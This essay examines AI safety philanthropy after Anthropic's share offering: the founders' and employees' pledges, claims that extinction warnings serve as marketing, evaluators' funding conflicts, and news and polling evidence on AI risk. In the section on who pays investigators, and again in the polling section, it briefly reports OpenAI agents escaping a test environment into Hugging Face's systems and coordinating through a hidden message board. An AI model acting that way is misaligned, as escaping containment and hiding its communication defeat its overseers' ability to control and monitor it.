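The founders' 80% pledge is the largest of Anthropic's three pledges and the least certain. In its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before selling shares, Anthropic described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The value of the founders' pledge depends heavily on when it is estimated. The newsletter estimated $37.8 billion in mid-2026, from rough ownership figures. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the October private price, and the Associated Press calculated $112 billion from the offering price.

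About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each given by newer staff. Employees' own pledges are estimated at $23 billion, or nearly $9 million per participant. Some of this money may sit for years in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

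Nobody has to spend any of this money on AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving, perhaps to help with AI's effects on jobs. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. But the AI safety field is so small that even a small share of the money would transform it. One per cent of Anthropic's three pledges would be $2.6 billion, about five times what all donors gave the field in 2025.

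The OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board, which gives it legal power to restrain the company. Anthropic's fund has no such power over Anthropic, which owns it outright. But OpenAI's directors failed to keep Sam Altman out in 2023, when employees threatened to leave, and the foundation now has another reason not to intervene, because it would have less money for its work on disease if it slowed OpenAI down and the shares fell.

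### Fear as a business strategy

Many critics think that company leaders talk about extinction because it helps them sell products or win favourable rules. One of the best versions of this argument is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published in April 2026 by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decisions. It starts with the cigarette executives who met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and Meta and YouTube were still doing so in 2026, when their experts told a court that the evidence of addictive design was too weak.

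AI executives volunteer that their product could end civilisation, which no earlier industry did. Even nuclear power companies, which really could cause catastrophes, always played down the danger. Kayser-Bril's explanation is that a huge future danger makes the provable harms of the present look small. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened to impose expensive duties on companies concerning discrimination and other documented problems. A politician who fears for civilisation will spend less time on a biased hiring program and will want advice from the few people who understand AI, most of whom work for the companies.

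Part of his evidence is the timing. Official American and European papers from 2016 and 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in her annual address, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. Executives who signed the pause letter, such as Elon Musk, did not pause their own AI development. The theory does not depend on a secret meeting, because executives only had to notice that the message worked and keep using it.

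Other critics suggest that talk of AI risk also attracts investors, who may conclude that a machine able to overpower humanity must be worth a great deal. David Sacks and others accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic CEO claps back after Trump officials accuse firm of AI fear-mongering*. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review called Anthropic's messaging a master class in "narrative capture". The examples included two claims that make a chatbot sound like more than office software: one co-founder told economists and bankers that the singularity had already begun, and another told the pope that the company kept finding signs of something like joy and fear in its models.

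Some of the European history fits badly with the theory that the companies' warnings were a plan to escape the AI Act. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter. They did sign the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety organised it. The AI Act that negotiators agreed in December 2023, after these warnings, kept its rules on hiring and credit and added duties for the most powerful models. The European Commission did not propose delaying important parts of the law until November 2025, when officials were worried about Europe's competitiveness.

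### What leaders said before they had products

Several of these leaders were worried about AI before their companies had products to sell. In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for this century. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Private documents are better evidence, as they were in the tobacco lawsuits. Musk's dispute with OpenAI has made some of Altman's old emails public. In one from May 2015, Altman told Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if Google did not get there first. This matches what he was saying publicly. Musk's lawyers offered a less flattering interpretation, that Altman had played on Musk's fears to get money from him.

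The strongest part of the marketing argument is that warnings about AI risk can attract particular investors and employees, though they are unlikely to sell many chatbots. Tallinn and Moskovitz were already paying for work on extinction risk when they invested in Anthropic, and a founder who thought the risk was nonsense would have had less to offer them. Many researchers who joined the company presumably wanted to work for people who shared their fears. The founders' concern could have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars to them even if it was completely sincere.

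Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have good reason to want a careful supplier. It is normal for a salesperson to say that a model is safe, but awkward to say that models like it may kill everyone. Leaders of AI companies have tended to make the second claim less often as their companies grew. By November 2023 Altman was saying that he did not think we would all go extinct. In the video that Anthropic made for investors before its offering, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and then of the need to address the risks carefully, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

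Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. This is weak evidence for either side. Shareholders can sue a company that sells shares without disclosing a danger it knows about, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warning included whether or not anyone believed it.

### Rivals, regulators and lawsuits

Several prominent people in the AI industry have played down fears of AI or opposed strict regulation, which would be surprising if those fears were good for the whole industry. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has perhaps earned more from AI than any other company, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president funded a super PAC that opposes strict regulation. These people know the business well,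 and their behavior suggests they think talk of extinction costs them money.

This reply is a stronger argument against the idea of an industry-wide strategy than against a charge aimed only at Anthropic, because one company can gain from a reputation for caution even if its rivals lose from public fear of AI. It would be more useful to ask whether Anthropic also loses anything by taking its position.

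Anthropic does seem to lose something because of its views on safety. In its prospectus, it told investors to expect "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of them, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute over using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Relations had been better in July 2025, when Anthropic received a defence contract worth up to $200 million, which Amodei cited when he answered Sacks. The dispute shows that Anthropic will accept losses for its policies on military use of AI, but not that its warnings of extinction caused those losses.

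Warnings also create legal risk. By November 2026, AI companies faced lawsuits over loss of control of their systems, according to *AISN #86*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An executive who has said for years that the product might escape human control makes the plaintiff's job easier, because courts often ask whether the company knew of the danger.

The charge that Anthropic seeks rules that favour it has more support, though a company can do that and still sincerely want regulation. Anthropic backed SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its support is hard to describe as an attack on start-ups. But in October 2026 somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged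 the bill stronger than the main alternative in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

Calls for a slowdown raise the same problem. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the heads of several leading companies asked for slower development. Slowing down would cost these companies revenue, which suggests that they mean it. But it would also make it harder for anyone to overtake them, and they lose no revenue by asking for a collective slowdown until somebody agrees to it.

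### How much a self-interested warning is worth

A bad motive makes a warning less informative without making the danger smaller. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI danger is real. A leader with nothing to gain would warn of it in 90% of cases where the danger is real and in 10% of cases where it is not. After hearing this leader's warning, the listener should raise the estimate to 50%.

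If the leader profits from warnings and would give one in 60% of the cases where there is no danger, the listener's estimate should rise only to about 14%. If the leader would give the warning equally often whether or not there is danger, the estimate should stay at 10%, and it never falls below that. Someone who decides that Amodei is only advertising should therefore ignore what he says about extinction and look at other evidence, rather than conclude that the danger is imaginary.

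The same calculation applies to reassurance. Huang sells the chips that most AI runs on, so his comparison of AI to a microwave oven should hardly lower anyone's estimate of the risk either.

### Berger's forecast

Until now, most AI safety money has come from a fortune made at Facebook. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone public. TNW traced the figure to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to about $37 billion a year.

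The assumed payout of 10% a year is the doubtful part of the estimate. American law requires most private foundations to pay out only about 5% a year, which would halve the total. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and that minimum is less than 1% of its stake. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce under $4 billion a year. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

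Even the low figure is several times the AI safety field's budget, so the money could matter a great deal even if it falls short of Berger's forecast. It could also make the field less dependent on one foundation. Berger does not expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant and says that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Thousands of newly rich employees will disagree about what to fund, and a critic turned down by one can ask another. But nearly all of them will hold shares in the same company, so although the field would have many more donors, their fortunes would rise and fall together.

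### Who pays the investigators

Redwood Research may be an example of this dependence. Coefficient Giving granted it $36.6 million in November 2025. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood and METR for help. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the investigators reported that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board.

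Berger defends this arrangement by saying that governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". This is a good defence so far, because Redwood's money came mostly from donors whose fortune does not depend on OpenAI, and nobody else was ready to do the work in July. That would change if Anthropic's employees became Redwood's main donors. Redwood would then be investigating OpenAI with money from shareholders of OpenAI's chief rival, and readers might reasonably suspect it of being too harsh on OpenAI as well as too gentle with Anthropic.

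In the discussion that the grantmaker Austin Chen started, the estimated chance of an 80% fall in AI companies' value within two years was 10%. The effect on an evaluator would depend on how much of its money comes from people who hold AI shares. Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year, and its donors give a fixed fraction of their wealth. An 80% fall would cut its income to $16 million if a quarter of the money comes from people who hold AI shares, to $12 million if half does, and to $4 million if all of it does. In the last case, it would probably have to dismiss most of its staff.

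If such a fall has a 10% chance of happening, the average loss for the most exposed group is only 8% of its income. But the loss would be concentrated in one case out of ten, in which an evaluator would lose most of its researchers. In the other nine, it would keep nearly all of them. Donors outside AI would also be exposed to some extent, since Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, has spent enormous sums on AI.

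Savings can keep an organization running when its income falls. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The newsletter rightly treats this as a sign of fragility, but Redwood went on working. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million, enough for another two years at that rate. Large grants often arrive in one payment, so a steep fall in income may not disrupt an organization's work.

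A crash might not increase the world's need for evaluators, though TNW suggests it would. Companies short of money might dismiss their safety teams and rush products out, but they would also train fewer very large models, which would reduce some of the danger. Evaluators with savings could also hire people the companies had let go.

A crash is also a separate problem from bias. If an evaluator found something so bad that Anthropic's shares fell by 5%, the company would lose about $75 billion in value. Under the same rule, an evaluator that gets all of its $20 million from Anthropic's shareholders would lose $1 million, a small loss for the most important finding it would ever make. Its staff have much more to fear from a few annoyed donors not renewing their grants, even if the share price never moves.

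### A statement against Anthropic

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) sets out the three main charges in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as an advantage. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. It has also lobbied to weaken safety bills.

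The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, as it had the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. The Center got nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. That it organised the statement anyway suggests that donors do not simply buy the loyalty of the groups they fund.

Some signatories had more to lose. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, which has the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Nate Soares runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded and Tallinn supported for years. The chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found, also signed, though the institute's endowment makes them hard to punish. These signatures are good evidence against the simplest theory of capture, which is that people who take money from a company's investors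 will not attack the company.

It is weaker evidence about the dependence now forming. Most of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so the signatories risked the goodwill of old donors, and perhaps their chances with new ones, but not any grants they were already getting from Anthropic's staff. Better evidence would come from comparing groups whose leaders signed with similar groups whose leaders did not. If the signatories' groups grow more slowly over the next few years while doing equally good work, the new money will have had an effect without anyone making a threat.

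None of the roughly 90 people listed on the statement's website gives Redwood or METR as an employer. The list does not show why. Staff at the two organisations may have disagreed with the statement, thought that people who test Anthropic's models should not also campaign against the company, or worried about losing access.

Some signatories had interests opposed to Anthropic's. Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on freely available models. Tim Estes chairs Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group that praised AI in its election advertisements. Their presence broadened the coalition, which had over 1,000 signatures within a week, but made it less clear what the signatories wanted instead, because some would like Anthropic to stop and others would like to overtake it.

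Investors did not seem troubled. The shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day of trading, while Coxon and more than 100 other protesters stood outside the company's headquarters.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic told Nolan that it has tried to start a "race to the top", to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". The idea is that a careful company at the front of the field sets a standard that customers and governments then expect other companies to meet. Some evidence supports this. In September 2023, Anthropic published rules for matching its precautions to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar rules within a year.

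But companies can copy a retreat on safety as easily as an improvement. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers. Every company in the race can say this about the others, and if all of them do, none will stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Mowshowitz is kinder, and thinks Anthropic may be the best of the available companies and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". These judgements differ mainly over how hard the problem is, and neither the company's sincerity nor its donors' shareholdings can settle that.

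### Rules for conflicted money

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a drug company pays the people who test its drugs, the usual safeguards include disclosure, independent review and other sources of funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says AI safety has none of these. That claim is too strong, because Coefficient Giving has a detailed conflict-of-interest policy and publishes most of its grants, but it is fair for much of the field.

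Disclosure is the easiest remedy. An evaluator could state at the top of each report what share of its income comes from people who hold stock in the company it has examined, or in a competitor, and whether any of its own staff hold such stock. SaferAI could start doing this now. Readers could then discount a favourable score, though they would not know by how much.

Donors can deal with the risk of a crash by selling AI shares and buying other assets. It is best to do this before making the grant, because an evaluator that receives shares has to make the same decision with fewer advisers. Donors could go further and give an endowment. To spend $20 million a year indefinitely, a group needs roughly $500 million in ordinary investments, about 0.7% of what Anthropic's fund was worth in November. A group with an endowment could publish whatever it liked about the donor, but it could also become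 lazy because nobody could cut off its funding.

Recusal means that people with a stake in a decision leave it to others. A grantmaker who owns Anthropic shares, or whose spouse works there, would take no part in grants to groups that evaluate Anthropic or its rivals. Only a few dozen people worldwide make AI safety grants, and many of them have friends, former colleagues or relatives at the company, so a strict rule might leave almost nobody to decide. Donors could avoid this problem by giving a fixed sum to a panel from outside the field, such as auditors and aviation safety experts, who would know less about AI but would have no shares at stake.

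Public money depends least on AI share prices, though a crash would also reduce tax revenue. But Berger points out that the publicly funded American and British institutes have struggled to keep staff, who can earn far more at AI companies. Public money is also not always separate from private money, since the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million programme on AI safety was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. A compulsory fee on AI developers might work better. The US drug regulator already charges companies to review their medicines, and the companies cannot choose the reviewers or withhold the fee because they dislike the result.

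None of these rules would give an evaluator access to a company's models. METR deliberately found donors outside the usual network, but it can test unreleased models only because OpenAI and Anthropic allow it to, and either company could refuse after a damaging report. Only a legal right of access would remove the pressure this creates, and it would cost donors nothing.

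## What news coverage and opinion experiments show

Most people learn about AI risk from the news. In the best counts available, which stop in 2024, human extinction makes up only a small part of what reporters write about AI's harms. If donors had made extinction unusually prominent, one would expect it to make up much of that coverage.

### Sorting articles by harm

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries. They used a language model to find the 12,385 articles that described a harmful effect of AI and to sort each effect into one of seven categories. The table gives the five largest categories for the United States. The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several harms.

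| Type of harm | Share of US articles that described any harm |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harms | 37.3% |
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

The 20.0% figure for AI system safety is much too high as an estimate of extinction coverage, because the category also includes problems such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. It is also a share of only the articles that described harm, and about 60% of the articles the team downloaded described none. If the American articles were typical, roughly 8% of all articles about AI mentioned a safety failure of any kind.

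*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of 27 countries, gave existential risk its own category. That category ranked fifth of six, ahead only of environmental risks. The two studies' samples cover the same period and probably share many articles, so the second study adds precision more than independent confirmation.

Within the United States, safety stories in right-leaning outlets dwelt on AI destroying humanity or escaping control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that don't work properly. The team gave examples of this pattern but no counts. The pattern does not fit well with the idea that donors planted the extinction stories, because the best-known outlets that have hosted Tarbell fellows are not on the right.

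The sample has large gaps. The team found 178,172 suitable web addresses but could download articles from only 17.5% of them, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. The sample therefore largely lacks newspapers that charge their readers. It also excludes articles in other languages and everything published since October 2024, including coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The method gives a front-page lead the same weight as a short item that few people read, so stories about extinction could be rare in the count and still include several of the biggest AI stories of 2023.

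### Before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. Articles per month rose from 132 to 842, and the share containing the language of danger, such as words for risks, warnings or weapons, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

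These figures imply that articles with such language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If their share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317. Roughly four-fifths of the increase therefore came from reporters writing more about AI, and only a fifth from a larger share of their articles using such language. The search engine that supplied the articles may favour recent ones, which would exaggerate the growth, but a product launch still explains the growth much better than any grant does.

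The team also read 400 sentences that used words about danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuse, such as fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences that presented AI as a threat without explaining what it might do also doubled, to nearly 30%. The period includes the pause letter and ends the day after the extinction statement, so the letters may explain some of these vague sentences.

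### Whom reporters quote

Writers on AI and the media often repeat that ten scholars receive about 70% of the space given to AI experts. Ryazanov and colleagues describe these as the ten most cited scholars. The figure comes from the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), whose finding was narrower.

The institute's researchers identified the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, then counted how often 114 major news outlets mentioned each one between September 1980 and September 2019. The ten most-mentioned academics in each country received 70% of the American mentions and 76.9% of the British ones, while the ten most-cited received only 3.6% and 7.5%. These percentages are shares of the mentions of those academics, not of all the space given to experts, and the count ended three years before ChatGPT was released.

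The study suggests how a few people can come to dominate a debate like the one over AI risk without a donor choosing them, though it doesn't show who dominates that debate today. It found no relationship between academics' scholarly citations and their news mentions, but the 16% of academics with ties to industry received 64.8% of the mentions. Companies have large press offices, and journalists told the researchers that they return to people who answer quickly and speak well. Some admitted to reusing quotations from other articles, so one appearance tends to lead to more. Fame may also lead to industry ties, because companies like to hire academics who are already famous.

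More recent evidence also suggests that AI coverage relies heavily on industry. In a study of The New York Times, Tech Policy Press reports that 67% of the people quoted on AI worked for commercial technology companies, while civil society groups supplied 3.5% of the people mentioned. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies that found coverage was led by industry and mostly positive. Company leaders sometimes warn of extinction themselves, so industry quotes are not always reassuring. Still, companies' press offices are probably a bigger concern than Tarbell's fellows for anyone worried about how money affects the news.

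### Bad news about everything

News coverage of AI is more cautionary in North America than in China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations in these regions. Cautionary morals, about matters such as risk, regulation and harm, were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions.

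Someone could cite that gap as evidence that donors manufactured the fear of AI, so Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or not at all.

| Articles with a negative tone | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 33.1% | 12.8% to 14.7% |
| Mainly about something else | 40.8% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American outlets were more negative than outlets elsewhere on all subjects, though they were less negative about AI than about other subjects. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone, the regional gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0.

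Adjusting for tone may remove too much, because an article about an AI system that ruined somebody's life is negative because of what the system did, and that is part of the concern about AI. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing, and it suggests that much of the gloom is journalistic habit. Editors already lead with crime and political scandal, so they don't need grant funding as a reason to lead with AI fraud. The remaining 5 points could reflect donors, louder critics, or the fact that many of the companies are American. The articles end in September 2024, so Piper and Pearman cannot say whether AI still gets milder treatment.

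### Do extinction warnings distract people?

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has had influential support. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The UK parliament's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. One reason to expect distraction, according to an academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, is that books about superintelligence tell wonderful stories, which makes the subject easy to talk about whether or not it is where the greatest risk lies.

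Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, either all about existential risks, all about present dangers or all about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

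Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter. The table shows how the group that read about existential risks differed from the control group.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
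| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Running many tests will produce some striking results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Only the two results for catastrophe and the +0.18 result clearly remained statistically significant. The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and did not reliably reduce concern about anything else. In every group, including the control group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

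The effect of −0.42 is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right, and it only narrowly failed the corrected test. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people for their third experiment, partly to check the earlier results, and did not find the effect again. Chance is the most likely explanation for the earlier result.

These experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect readers within minutes, but they cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also give catastrophe a higher score without lowering their score for discrimination, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a senator with one free hour has to choose. At Bletchley Park, present harms had to share one of the four discussions of risk. Critics have this kind of competition in mind, and surveys of newspaper readers cannot rule it out.

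One subject can also gain attention without another losing it. In Silva's count of conference papers, the share about AI ethics held steady while the share about AI safety grew more than tenfold. A proper test of the argument would check whether foundations with nearly constant total budgets cut their grants for work on present harms when they began funding AI safety. Another would compare the hours that legislative committees spent on each subject before and after May 2023.

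### Messages that might make people act

Campaigners usually want people to act, which takes more than agreeing that a catastrophe is possible. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which warnings would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people, using 18 short messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

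Among the message themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Emotional messages could also do badly. One of the worst on mental health described an AI therapist that "made me doubt what’s even real anymore".

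This method ranks messages against each other. Nobody gave an opinion both before and after reading, so the test doesn't show that the messages about jobs changed minds or that those about extinction failed to. People may also be wrong about what would make them act.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants a public movement for AI regulation, and the results support the strategy they recommend. But they had little reason to make extinction look unimportant. They accept that the danger of extinction is real and hope that rules won through public concern about jobs and children will also guard against it. If other groups follow their advice, AI safety money will pay for campaigns that hardly mention extinction.

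Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for safety rules may gain little by frightening people first.

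### What the polls ask

The polling company YouGov found in 2023 that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. In March 2026 YouGov asked more broadly about any technology ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. Misinformation worried 84% and privacy 83%.

Polls since then have produced some alarming headlines. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) appeared in mid-September and probably used the Politico poll that *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered two days later. The highest figure comes from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac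 University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September.

| Date | What the poll measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| May and June 2026 | Belief that AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% |
| Mid-September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Late September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

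Quinnipiac's and Jain's questions are too different to show that fear nearly tripled over the summer, after Coxon's resignation and the reported escape of two OpenAI models. Somebody who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned and tell Jain's pollsters that extinction is unlikely. Wording can also affect answers in less obvious ways. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thought that asking "how concerned, if at all" people were had probably biased YouGov's results.

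When Quinnipiac repeated one of its March questions in September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as before. There is no sign that Coxon's resignation made Americans more pessimistic about AI in general, though a question about daily life could miss a change in longer-term fears, such as fear of extinction.

YouGov's long-term comparison is the most useful for judging what campaigns achieve. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Public First Action's $15 million campaign aimed at conservatives did not visibly make them more afraid of extinction, though it may have prevented a fall in concern or changed their views on regulation.

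Party loyalty may explain the split between liberals and conservatives better than improvements in AI do, since both groups saw the same products. President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, and several of the industry's leaders have become his allies, which gives liberals a political reason to distrust AI and conservatives one to defend it.

Recent polls also partly support Adelstein's point that the public and donors have different worries. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that more Americans now think AI is moving too fast, and that young adults are driving a rise in concern about the environment and education. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so an executive's signature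 on a warning may impress reporters more than it does their readers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans want development to slow down but not stop.

### Attention without urgency

Dramatic claims attract attention more reliably than they persuade people. The retitled video about "murder" and the open letters of 2023 reached people who would never have read a technical paper. But the attention is often brief. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and that the later Bletchley summit had little effect. This is a rough measure, because people who fear extinction may search for other words.

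The largest danger does not always make the most gripping story, so a system that rewarded drama alone would not necessarily favour claims about extinction. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after reports linking a chatbot to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Parents could imagine losing a child much more easily than the end of humanity.

The persuasive effect is even weaker, though not zero. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines can make catastrophe seem slightly more plausible. But people who believe AI could be catastrophic rarely treat it as a political priority. Of the 27% of voters in Jain's survey who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, about nine in ten did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Some may feel that nothing they do would help, and others may have given a pollster an answer they don't quite believe.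 Another commenter on the forum post noticed the same pattern with climate change, where more than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but Europe's green parties had not seen a surge in votes.
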